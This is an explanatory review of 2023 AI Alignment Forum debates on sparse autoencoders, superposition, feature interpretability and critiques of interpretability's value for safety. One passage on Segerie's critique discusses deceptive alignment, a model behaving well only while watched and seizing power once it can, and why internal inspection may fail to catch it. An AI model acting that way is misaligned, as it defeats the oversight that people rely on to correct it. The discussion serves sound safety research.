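# Interpretability on the AI Alignment Forum, July to December 2023: sparse autoencoders, representation engineering and their critics

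## Background: why single neurons are hard to read, and how a sparse autoencoder works

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Anyone who runs a model can record every number it computes, but the numbers are unlabeled. In the second half of 2023, AI safety researchers disagreed about how best to interpret them and whether doing so would make dangerous systems safer. Mechanistic interpretability works from the bottom up, matching a network's components to steps of an algorithm that a person can follow. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) contrasts it with representation engineering, in which researchers locate a broad concept such as honesty in a model's activity and strengthen or weaken it directly.

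Much of the argument took place on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on keeping powerful AI systems in line with human values. The team behind the discussion site LessWrong launched it in 2018 and runs it. According to the forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a 2021 FAQ, only 50 to 100 vetted members can post without review. Everyone else submits work for approval, or posts on LessWrong and waits for a member to promote it.

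The most ambitious hope for this research by mid-2023 appeared that May in *Interpretability Dreams*, by Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic (Olah, 2023). Olah argued that safety calls for claims such as "a model will never lie", while machine learning normally considers only average performance over a known range of inputs. If researchers had a complete list of the properties a network represents, they might be able to check them one by one, an idea known as enumerative safety. Olah called this highly speculative and gave it a significant chance of failing.

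The main texts of the next six months were these:

- 17 August: Charbel-Raphaël Segerie posts *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), a critique of most of the 20 routes to safety on a list by the researcher Neel Nanda.
- September: Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) publish *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.
- October: Zou and colleagues publish their paper on representation engineering.
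- 4 October: Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), at Anthropic, publish *Towards Monosemanticity*, which applies sparse autoencoders to a one-layer language model.
- 1 December: Forum members publish the dialogue "How useful is mechanistic interpretability?"

### Neurons with several meanings

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. A list of n numbers is also a vector, an arrow in a space of n dimensions. Most of what follows concerns directions in that space.

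In a transformer, the design behind modern language models, one such vector per token runs through all the layers. This is called the residual stream. It starts as a code for the token. Each layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting code and everything the earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared it to a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. The two kinds of layer are attention layers, which move information from one token's stream to another's, and MLP layers, which process each token's vector separately. An MLP layer consists of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple non-linear function. This function is often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers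 unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Neurons are the obvious place to start interpreting a model. In an MLP layer, ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which encourages training to align meanings with individual neurons. The residual stream has no special axes, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behavior.

A neuron sometimes has one clear meaning. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular angle, and supports this with seven separate lines of evidence. But the same network contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. It detects whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets as separate cases, not some subtle feature that cats and cars share. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and a neuron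 with one meaning is called monosemantic. The problem seems to be worse in language models. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in their small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Polysemantic neurons also make the connections between neurons hard to study. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections that nobody can consider individually.

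### Superposition, and why it needs rare features

The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions. Features are properties of the input, such as "this text is in Korean", and researchers usually take them to correspond to directions in activation space. The definition is unsettled, and Anthropic's interpretability team admitted in *Circuits Updates*, from May 2023, that "we don't really know what a 'feature' is". A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly so. Each neuron is one axis of this space, so under this hypothesis it can respond to several features.

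Overlap causes interference. When one feature is active, its vector has a component along its neighbours' directions, so the neighbours look slightly active too. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) investigated when representing more features is worth the interference. They trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features x into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it as x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). With five features, two dimensions and every feature active most of the time, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. With five equally important features, each active only 5% of the time, it kept all five and arranged them as a regular pentagon.

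Rarity matters because most of the harm from interference occurs when features are active together. If each feature is rare, this seldom happens, and what remains is the faint false signal from a single active feature, which ReLU can remove. ReLU sets negative readings to zero, and a slightly negative bias b pushes small positive ones below zero so that they are removed too. Without the ReLU, storing extra features is never worthwhile, however rare they are.

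All of this comes from synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much would carry over to real networks. But the basic account has lasted. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, gives the same two conditions, sparsity and some tolerance for interference, and adds that frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions of their own. Training is not guaranteed to provide those directions.

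### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is real, a researcher who records activation vectors still doesn't know the feature directions or which features are active at a given moment. Even if the directions were known, an activation vector alone wouldn't determine how strongly each feature is active, because there are more features than numbers in the vector. Sparsity makes the problem tractable, because if only a few features can be active at once, most of the candidate solutions are ruled out. Mathematicians have studied this under the names compressed sensing and sparse coding since well before language models existed.

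The method that became standard on the Forum goes back to 13 December 2022, when Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the company Conjecture, posted an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Sparse coding had already been tried on language models; Cunningham and colleagues cite work from 2021 that applied it to the residual stream. The interim report added evidence that a sparse autoencoder, a very simple tool, might be enough to extract features from superposition.

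The tool is a small network with one hidden layer, which takes an activation vector x and tries to reproduce it. The hidden layer is usually wider than x, often many times wider, with one unit for each feature the researcher hopes to find. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the first step is the encoder:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

The encoder first subtracts the bias b_d, a fixed baseline vector, from its input. Each row of the matrix W_e then measures how far the remainder points in one direction. The second bias, b_e, sets a threshold for each unit, and ReLU turns anything below the threshold into zero. The result, f, is a list of non-negative feature strengths.

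The second step is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation vector:

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The columns of W_d are the feature directions, and together they form the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength, adds up the results, and puts the baseline back. Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to make the following loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

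The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, known as the L1 penalty, grows in proportion to the total feature strength and so favours reconstructions that use few features. Without it, a wide hidden layer could copy x in many meaningless ways. The directions must also have a fixed length. Otherwise training could lower the penalty without using fewer features, by making every direction ten times longer and every strength ten times smaller.

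The number λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Cunningham and colleagues found that dictionaries trained with a larger λ rebuilt the activations less faithfully overall. This happens because the sparsity penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate features. For example, if a single feature has true strength 2 and λ is 1, the loss is (2 − f)² + f, where f is the autoencoder's estimate, and it is smallest at f = 1.5. In general, the best possible autoencoder subtracts λ/2 from the strength of every isolated feature and sets any weaker than λ/2 to zero. Sharkey raised this systematic underestimation in a later review of the interim report, and a reader worked out the example above in a reply.

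### A worked example with three features in a plane

An example with three features in two dimensions is enough to show what the method can and cannot do. The features' directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ are arrows of length 1 at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, so the dot product of any two different directions is −0.5. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement optimal for three equally important and equally rare features. The example assumes that training has already found these directions, that the encoder and decoder share them ("tied" weights), and that both biases are zero. Each unit then computes the dot product of x with its own direction.

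If feature 1 is active at strength 1, then x = d₁ and the three raw readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, leaving 1, 0 and 0, so the decoder returns exactly d₁. Without the ReLU, the decoder would include the two false readings and return 1.5 times the true vector.

If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, then x = d₁ + d₂. Unit 1 receives 1 from feature 1 and −0.5 from feature 2, so it outputs 0.5. Unit 2 also outputs 0.5. Unit 3 receives −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The reconstruction is 0.5d₁ + 0.5d₂, which is half of x. Since x has length 1, the squared error is 0.25.

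| Active features | Readings after ReLU | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | exact | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | half the true vector | 0.25 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | exact (the true vector is zero) | 0 |

In the last row, three equal arrows at these angles cancel out, so the autoencoder reproduces the vector perfectly but misses every feature. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found the right features.

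How much the bad rows matter depends on how often they come up. If each feature is independently active 1% of the time, about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active half the time, the figure is 57%.

No choice of encoder weights and biases lets one ReLU layer read all the single features and all the pairs correctly in this plane. A slower search would find the pairs, because only one combination of at most two features adds up to a sum such as d₁ + d₂. Bricken and colleagues tried stronger algorithms of this kind but chose the weaker encoder, partly because they worried that a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot access, whereas an autoencoder has much the same architecture as the model's own MLP layers.

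### What the interim report found

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge first tested the method on artificial data, where they knew the true directions. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space, mixed about five at a time to make artificial activations, and trained autoencoders on the mixtures. To score the result, they matched each true direction with the most similar one in the learned dictionary and averaged the similarities. An autoencoder could in principle reconstruct the data well using the wrong directions, so they had not assumed the method would work. The autoencoders recovered the true directions almost completely when λ was within a range spanning nearly a factor of ten. Dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary still worked.

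The results were much less clear on a real language model, a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters. Its true features were unknown, so the team looked for indirect signs that had accompanied success on the artificial data. One was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes, on the reasoning that there are many wrong answers but only one right one. The dictionaries often disagreed. Another was the appearance of dead units, which never respond to anything and suggest that the dictionary has more entries than it needs. None appeared even in the largest dictionaries. The team very tentatively took this as evidence that the model had more than 100,000 features in a residual stream of 256 dimensions. At that ratio, extracting a large model's features might take more compute than training it.

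Sharkey later regretted publishing that number, which readers took more seriously than its caveats warranted, and strongly suspected that the autoencoders had been trained too little. In June 2023 other researchers reproduced the artificial-data result and released their code, since the original code was proprietary. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* also mentions a successful replication by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic, and a recent update that showed promise on extremely small language models. Sharkey estimated that the report brought this line of research forward by 0.1 to 4 months.

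Because of the cost, the interim report had ended by leaning towards building models without superposition instead. Anthropic's team spent a good deal of time on that approach before giving it up. Bricken and colleagues explain why with an example in which a single neuron can only be on or off, and four features that never occur together each predict a different next token. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the model's average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it responds in the same way to two of them, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. The model predicts better when the neuron is ambiguous, even though nothing is in superposition. Training a language model for prediction will therefore tend to produce polysemantic neurons whatever the architecture, and Anthropic turned to using sparse autoencoders to decompose models that had already been trained.

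## The case for sparse autoencoders, and the dispute over what their features are

By mid-2023 sparse autoencoders had recovered known features from artificial data, but nobody had shown convincingly that they worked on a real language model. Two papers that autumn argued that they did, reporting many features whose meaning a person could recognize. It is harder to tell whether a model actually computes with those features, and by December researchers on the Forum were arguing about it.

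### Features in the residual stream

Cunningham and colleagues worked with Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open language models with 6 and 24 layers. They trained each autoencoder on 10 to 50 million activation vectors, mostly from the residual stream.

They judged features in bulk with an automatic score that OpenAI researchers had introduced that May. A language model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a short description of the feature. It then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on other passages, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. In one dictionary, a feature for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, a feature for legal terms scored 0.19, and one for "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

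Those numbers are modest, but the claim was about how the features compared with alternatives. The team scored four alternatives in the same way: the model's own axes, random directions, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds the directions along which the data vary most, while ICA looks for statistically independent directions. In the early layers of Pythia-70M, the autoencoder's features did far better than all four. By layer 4 they were about level with ICA, and in the last layer their advantage had almost gone. The authors thought the scoring method might partly explain the decline, since late features are often easiest to understand from their effect on the output, which the describing model was not given.

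They also tested whether the features affect behavior. In the test sentences, Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, so the model should predict "Bob". The team ran the model on the same sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and recorded the feature strengths in one layer. Then they ran the original sentence, set some of the features to the recorded values, and measured how close the predictions came to those for the Vanessa sentence. In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, getting equally close took fewer changes and a smaller total edit with autoencoder features than with PCA directions. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage. Unlike PCA, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations imperfectly, so some gap remained however many features the team changed.

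When they announced the paper on the Forum, the authors wrote that they had not found all the features. In a preliminary test on GPT-2 small, they replaced one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 2.6, even though they had trained the autoencoder specifically to preserve the model's predictions.

### *Towards Monosemanticity*

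Bricken and colleagues studied a much simpler model in more depth, a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders of many sizes, each on 8 billion activation vectors, and concentrated on one with 4,096 features.

One of these features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron matches the feature, and the one with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The researchers also used the feature to steer the model. When they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its maximum, the model produced Arabic script.

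The authors had picked that feature because it was easy to check. To assess typical features, one author rated how interpretable 162 features and neurons were, on a scale that ran up to 14, without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activity, because a neuron can seem to have one meaning if you look only at its strongest responses. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis.

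Features also did better than neurons in automatic tests. Anthropic's model Claude wrote a description of each feature and neuron, and the descriptions of features predicted activity better. Claude then used the descriptions to predict which output tokens each feature or neuron would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

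When the team replaced the layer's activations with reconstructions from the features, the model kept 79% of the layer's contribution to its predictions. With the largest dictionary, which had 131,072 features, it kept 94.5%. These percentages make the reconstructions look better than they are, because the baseline is a model whose MLP layer outputs nothing, which is an unusually bad model. The team notes that a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP layer can reach similar figures. Recovering 79% of the loss therefore does not mean that anyone understands 79% of the layer.

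Universality was one of two further findings that became important in the later dispute. The team trained a second transformer from a different random start and looked for each feature's closest match in it. The median correlation was 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons. This suggests that the features are not accidents of one training run, although both models had the same design and data.

The other was feature splitting, in which one feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. A dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A dictionary of 4,096 had three. One responded more to letters, one more to digits, and the third, which puzzled the researchers at first, to base64 that encodes readable text. In a still larger dictionary, over a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context.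 The team conjectured that an ideal set of "true features" exists and that small dictionaries summarize it, but acknowledged that the "correct number of features" might not be a well-posed question.

In its announcement, Anthropic's team said it felt for the first time that the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science". The engineering obstacle was large, since a dictionary 100 times wider than an MLP layer of 10,000 neurons needs about 20 billion parameters.

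The alignment researcher Abram Demski welcomed the progress but called the approach a "weak method", meaning that confidence in it comes from experience, so whether it still works is an open question for each new kind of AI system. A strong method would come with an argument, ideally a proof, about which systems it works on. Another commenter preferred the phrase "empirically promising methods" and pointed out that most practical alignment techniques had kept working as models grew. That is a fair reply about scaling, but it doesn't address Demski's other complaint, that the paper said little about what it means to understand a network.

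### Two designs and a replication

The teams had worked separately, so each paper partly confirmed the other. They had also made different choices:

| | September paper (Pythia) | October paper (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 6 and 24 layers | 1 layer |
| Activations studied | Mainly the residual stream | MLP neurons |
| Encoder and decoder | Tied | Untied |
| Training vectors | 10 to 50 million | 8 billion |
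| Units that stop responding | Left alone | Reset during training |

With tied weights, the autoencoder uses the same direction to detect a feature and to rebuild it. Cunningham and colleagues expected the two directions to be nearly the same even without tying, and tying the weights halves the memory. Tying did no harm on the residual stream but sometimes did on MLP activations.

The argument for untying the encoder and decoder weights is that features overlap. Suppose two feature directions d₁ and d₂ have length 1 and a dot product of 0.8. With tied weights, whenever feature 2 is active at strength 1, the unit for feature 1 receives an input of 0.8, a large false signal. An untied encoder can instead use the direction (d₁ − 0.8d₂)/0.36, which gives exactly 1 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2. Its cosine similarity with d₁ is only 0.6. Bricken and colleagues saw something like this in their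 three base64 features, whose encoder directions tilted away from one another.

Neel Nanda, who was not on Anthropic's team, repeated the experiment on a different one-layer model, and Bricken and colleagues published a summary of his results with their paper. He found a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between a feature's encoder and decoder directions, which supports leaving them untied. The central result also held up, since six of the first eight ordinary features he looked at seemed interpretable, though the sample was very small and he did not present it as a rigorous test.

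He also found things that nobody could explain. About 92% of the ordinary features were spread across many neurons, with the ten most important neurons accounting for only a minor part of the direction. About 60% of all the units fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare units had the same encoder direction, though their decoder directions differed. A second autoencoder with a different random start learned the same direction. When Nanda forced an autoencoder to avoid that direction, a new cluster of rare units formed around another one. Removing the rare units barely affected the reconstruction, so they may only be a by-product of training. One commenter guessed that they were dying. In Anthropic's dictionary, which was trained with a more elaborate method of resetting units, only about 7% of units were of this kind.

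### The animal-drawing network

The dispute over the nature of features began in the comments under *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a dialogue between Ryan Greenblatt, Nanda and two others. Nanda argued for superposition by supposing an autoencoder with 16 times as many units as the layer has dimensions. If half of those units turn out to be interpretable, there are eight times as many meaningful directions as dimensions, and he asked what besides superposition could explain that.

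Lucius Bushnaq, another interpretability researcher, answered with a thought experiment about a network that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers convert each request into fifty numbers describing the animal, such as its size, furriness and tail length. The next thirty layers turn those numbers into a drawing by pure geometry, and nothing in them treats giraffes as a category. But an autoencoder trained on activations from these later layers, using many requests for different animals, will probably find features for "giraffe" and "elephant". A larger dictionary might add "fat giraffe".

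The researcher might then conclude that the network had squeezed thousands of animals into a small space. This would be misleading, because setting the fifty numbers by hand to suit a unicorn would produce a drawing of one even if the training data contained no unicorns, and a list of animals could not explain that. Bushnaq argued more generally that good variables for a computation combine freely and are often all active at once, as temperature and volume are in physics. A sparsity penalty selects against such variables.

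The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist thought the criticism was good but argued that language models differ from the animal network, which does only one task. A language model does a huge number of tasks, but only about one at a time. A code with separate variables for every task would need far more numbers than the model has, and would waste most of them on absurd combinations, such as the height of an animal together with the mood of a Latin verb. The sparsity is therefore real and comes from the tasks, since the variables for any one task are inactive most of the time, even if they are all active together when the task comes up.

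Nostalgebraist also expected the limited size of the dictionary to help. If each task has 50 underlying variables but 1,000 common combinations of them, such as particular animals, a dictionary with 50,000 units can cover 1,000 tasks by learning the variables but only 50 by learning the combinations. The shortage of units therefore counteracts the sparsity penalty, which favours combinations. Nostalgebraist accepted that with one task and a big dictionary, the autoencoder would go wrong as Bushnaq described.

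If this is right, enlarging the dictionary can obscure the underlying variables, because it leaves room for features that represent combinations of them. Anthropic's hundred features for "the" may be an example. Bricken and colleagues had acknowledged that the sparsity penalty might be creating a feature for "the in physics" out of two simpler ones, but they suspected that the model does use the combination to some extent. With separate features for "the" and for physics, the model could only add its predictions for words that follow "the" to its predictions for words that are common in physics. A dedicated feature allows a sharper prediction than the sum. Some combinations may therefore be real units of the model while others are not, and a researcher can't tell which from a sensible-looking label.

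### Networks with random weights

Sam Marks restated Bushnaq's worry as a concern that an autoencoder might pick up the structure of text itself from any network that processes text. Marks, Aaron Mueller and David Bau had already tried a partial test, randomizing the weights of Pythia-70M and training autoencoders on its MLP activations. The most interesting features they found responded to a single token, such as "man". Most of the rest were active on more than 10% of tokens with no visible pattern. When they randomized everything except the trained token embeddings, the best features responded to small families of words, such as "make", "makes" and "making". Features from the normal trained model looked much better.

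Adam Jermyn, a researcher at Anthropic, pointed out that the company had run a similar test with similar results. Greenblatt added the caveat that the trained and random networks had similar automatic scores. The random network's features had the higher median, and many of them responded to a single token, a pattern that is easy to describe and predict. Among the remaining features, those from the trained network scored higher. The trained network also did better in human ratings and on the test of output tokens, where the random network did no better than chance.

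The caveat turned out to apply widely. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared features from trained and random networks, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the main test, a language model read a feature's description and judged whether the highlighted tokens in a passage were the ones that activate it. In many settings the features of trained and random networks scored about the same, especially in the larger models. Scores fell almost to chance in a control that gave every token a new random code each time it appeared, which suggests that random networks pass on structure already in the text.

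However, the features were not equally good. In the later layers of trained models, they responded to a wider range of tokens, while those of random models stayed tied to one or a few. The team stressed that they were not claiming autoencoders learn nothing more from trained models. Their result does undermine high average scores as evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned, and both of the 2023 papers had relied partly on such scores.

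Even a clear win over random networks would not have answered Bushnaq's objection, because the animal-drawing network is also trained, and "giraffe" may show up only because of what it learned. Steering would not answer it either. Adding the "giraffe" direction to the activations would make the network draw a giraffe by setting all fifty numbers to suit one.

### Are the features basic units?

Anthropic's engineering approach partly succeeded. In May 2024, its paper *Scaling Monosemanticity* reported interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models at the time. But the reconstruction problem persisted at larger sizes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that inserting a dictionary with 16 million units into GPT-4 made its predictions only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of the compute.

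*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested the "true features" conjecture most directly. Canonical units would be unique, complete, and impossible to break down further. To test completeness, the researchers added units from a larger dictionary one by one to a smaller one. The reconstruction gets worse if a unit only repeats what the smaller dictionary already covers, because the same information is then counted twice, and improves if the unit adds something new. On GPT-2 small, they found many units that improved the reconstruction, including one for the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionaries were therefore missing some features entirely, rather than summarizing them.

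They then tried to break units down by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of the first. It split the unit for "Einstein" into pieces such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Given only the descriptions of a unit's pieces, a language model picked the right unit out of five 73% of the time. The pieces also resembled the units of smaller dictionaries. However, the pieces explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the breakdown was far from complete.

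The sparsity penalty can produce such combinations by itself. Suppose a network represents "blue" and "square" as two directions at right angles, each active at strength 1. If an autoencoder uses both directions, the penalty is 2. If it uses a single "blue square" direction of length 1, it can produce the same reconstruction with a strength of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41. With three colors and three shapes, a dictionary with room for nine combinations will tend to learn those instead of the six simple features.

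This is close to what Bushnaq had predicted for "giraffe", and it fits nostalgebraist's view that a shortage of units was limiting progress on the problem. It doesn't prove that GPT-2 computes with "scientist" and "Germany", since an autoencoder found those units too. Leask and colleagues were unsure whether canonical units exist at all, and they recommended choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. That is sensible for a practical tool, but it means abandoning the complete list of features that enumerative safety would need.

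Sharkey, who had led the 2022 interim report, had also become more cautious. Sharkey and colleagues describe a failure called feature absorption, in which a unit for words beginning with "e" doesn't activate on "elephant" because "elephant" has its own unit. Anyone who trusted the first unit's label would be wrong about that word. Results also depend on the training text. Autoencoders trained on ordinary text generally had no good unit for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts did. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reported hidden polysemanticity and redundancy among autoencoder units.

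People disagree partly because they mean different things by "feature". In *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability* (February 2026), Lawrence Chan observed that researchers asked for a definition tend to call features the "computational primitives" of the network's algorithm, and compare interpretability to recovering source code from a finished program. But a network might not have one clean algorithm to recover. In that case, the question of whether "giraffe" is a true feature would have no single answer, even for someone who knew every weight.

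Some researchers have turned to the weights. In Bushnaq's example, the weights determine what the later layers do with the fifty numbers, and studying this shows how the network draws. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a language model's weights into small components. The training method rewards components that stay faithful to the original weights and explain the model with as few parts as possible. Attention layers are built from parallel units called heads, but a component typically spans more than one head, so here too the divisions that engineers built into the model are not the natural ones. The paper traces how the model closes brackets and chooses between words like "his" and "her". It also reports changing the model's algorithm by editing the weights by hand.

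Weights are also ambiguous, because there are many ways to split the same matrix into parts. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, narrow the choice by tying each component to the activation features it reads or writes. They demonstrated this on Qwen-3-8B and used it to recover mechanisms behind the same kind of Alice-and-Bob sentence that Cunningham and colleagues had edited in 2023. Their method still depends on finding good features in the activations, so the dispute about what those features are applies to it too.

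## The case against: would understanding a model's parts make AI safer?

Even a perfect dictionary of features would reduce risk only if someone could use it. In August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued that hardly anyone had explained what it would be used for. Segerie taught courses on AI safety and regretted steering so many students towards interpretability. He went through the field's theories of impact, which are accounts of how research would reduce the danger from AI, and rejected nearly all of them. He still thought that some people should work on interpretability.

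### Whether other methods do the job better

Segerie's most general claim was that whatever you want to do with interpretability, you can probably do better without it. For example, Nanda had suggested that interpretability could help predict what future models will be able to do, and pointed to induction heads. These attention heads help a model continue a sequence it has already seen in the text, an ability that appears quite suddenly during training. Segerie replied that researchers can see the jump by measuring the loss and testing whether the model can copy random tokens. Looking inside the model only showed them that certain heads appeared at the same time.

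Segerie thought the same about deceptive alignment, in which a model with other aims behaves well because people are watching or training it. Much interpretability research is done mainly to catch such models. He cited researcher Evan Hubinger's eight-level scale of interpretability, on which only the top two levels offer any help against deception, and judged that the field had reached level two.

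Better tools might not be enough either, because a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when someone examines it. Hubinger compared such a model to a factory cleaning robot, which has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. A model might likewise have no plan for seizing power until it got the chance, so there would be no plan to find before then. Segerie preferred to keep models reasoning in plain English, which people can read. He expected that if DeepMind ever announced it had caught a model deceiving people, it would have done so mostly through ordinary prompting.

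The alignment researcher Richard Ngo objected to judging research this way. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo could not have justified astronomy by its practical value. Ngo thought that alignment researchers spend too much time reasoning backward from the outcome they want, and too little following whatever gives them useful feedback. Lucius Bushnaq defended interpretability on similar grounds that September in a public debate, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* (2023). He agreed that current work had basically no practical use, but thought this was normal for a new science.

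This is a good reason to do interpretability research, but it applies to any basic science and doesn't help us decide how many people should do it. Ngo partly agreed with Segerie on that question, and thought junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight. At the end of ARENA, a June 2023 course, 14 of the 16 student projects were about interpretability.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, hoped that interpretability would provide "affordances", things that researchers can do with a model that they couldn't do before. In debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other, each system could criticize the other's internal reasoning as well as its stated arguments. Researchers who knew what a model's decision depended on could more easily construct situations that would make it go wrong. After an alarming incident, they could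 investigate whether the cause was deception or ignorance. Shah didn't plan his daily work around these possibilities, but he was becoming keener on practical tasks, because failing at them shows people that they don't understand a model.

### A list of features is not a list of dangers

One of Segerie's main targets was enumerative safety, Olah's idea of checking a model's features one by one. If a researcher finds a unit that seems to represent a gun, the model might be dangerous, or it might just be able to recognize guns. Segerie compared features to atoms, because you can know how dangerous each atom is and still know little about the molecule they form.

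He also argued that the dangerous properties are high-level abilities, such as hacking or situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances). Situational awareness probably depends on features for the date, the location and what the user needs, and removing those would make the model less useful. Some of the danger may also lie outside the network. If a model looks up a recipe and follows it, nobody can explain its behavior from the network alone.

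Abram Demski was considering more interpretability work and read the post to see whether it would change his mind, which it mostly didn't. He agreed with Segerie about this version of enumerative safety, but he thought that much of the rest only showed that existing work was unimpressive. He considered that little evidence against a theory of impact, because "We can just do better work." His own plan was closest to "retargeting the search", which means finding where a system represents its goal and substituting a better one. Segerie had criticized this idea only briefly and had called it promising. Demski's reasoning is sound, though a poor record is still some evidence about how soon better work will arrive.

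A later reply, *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, concedes that understanding an AI neuron by neuron is neither likely nor desirable, and suggests that safety may not require it. Engineers can check that a bridge is stable without studying every crystal in the steel, because small-scale details affect large-scale behavior only through a few quantities such as heat and strain. Neural networks might separate into scales in the same way. Deception would then be a large-scale behavior, and if only a couple of such behaviors are active at each token, checking all of them could take little effort. The author didn't consider any of the post's scenarios more than 50% likely. They answer the claim that interpretability can't possibly work, without showing that it will work.

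### Whether the research could do harm

Segerie also thought that interpretability might make things worse. Researchers had already used what they learned about induction heads to design better architectures. Interpretability might also give people false confidence. Tests had shown that most saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classifier's decision, were misleading. He also suspected that some safety research mainly served to make the big AI companies look responsible.

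Shah answered that the main technical objections apply to almost all alignment work, since any method for building aligned models can also help someone build more capable ones, and training a model to satisfy a check partly trains it to fool the check. He suspected that Segerie wanted a very long pause in AI development, and wished Segerie had said in the post that he opposed nearly all alignment research. The suspicion had some basis, since Segerie had written, "Let's wait a couple of decades, then reconsider."

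### How much of a model must an explanation cover?

Ryan Greenblatt considered writing a similar critique, but Segerie's post dissuaded him. He thought Segerie went too far by extending doubts about mechanistic interpretability to less ambitious uses of a model's internals. In his December dialogue with colleagues, he and Buck Shlegeris doubted that bottom-up explanations capture enough of a model to be useful.

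The usual measure is loss recovered, which Bricken and colleagues had used to test their autoencoders. To test an explanation, researchers replace part of the model with whatever the explanation says that part does:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − loss with the explanation) / (baseline loss − loss of the original model)

For a single component, the baseline is often the model's loss when that component's output is fixed at its average. For a whole model, it might be the loss of a predictor that uses only the frequency of each word.

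In an invented example, a large model has a loss of 2.0, a small one has a loss of 2.1, and the baseline is 7.0.

| | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.0 | 0% |
| Explanation of the large model | 2.5 | 90% |
| Small model | 2.1 | 98% |
| Large model | 2.0 | 100% |

The small model "recovers" 98% of the large model's performance without explaining anything about it. An explanation that recovers 90% predicts text worse than the small model does, and an explanation would have to recover 99% to get even halfway from the small model to the large one. The 90% explanation might cover grammar and common facts, which both models have learned, and none of the abilities that only the large model has. If those abilities make the large model dangerous, the explanation could miss the danger completely.

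Greenblatt made a similar estimate for real models. He thought that an explanation recovering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would bring it down to the level of GPT-3.5, and that explanations of large models would need to recover about 99%. He described this as rough arithmetic that he should double-check.

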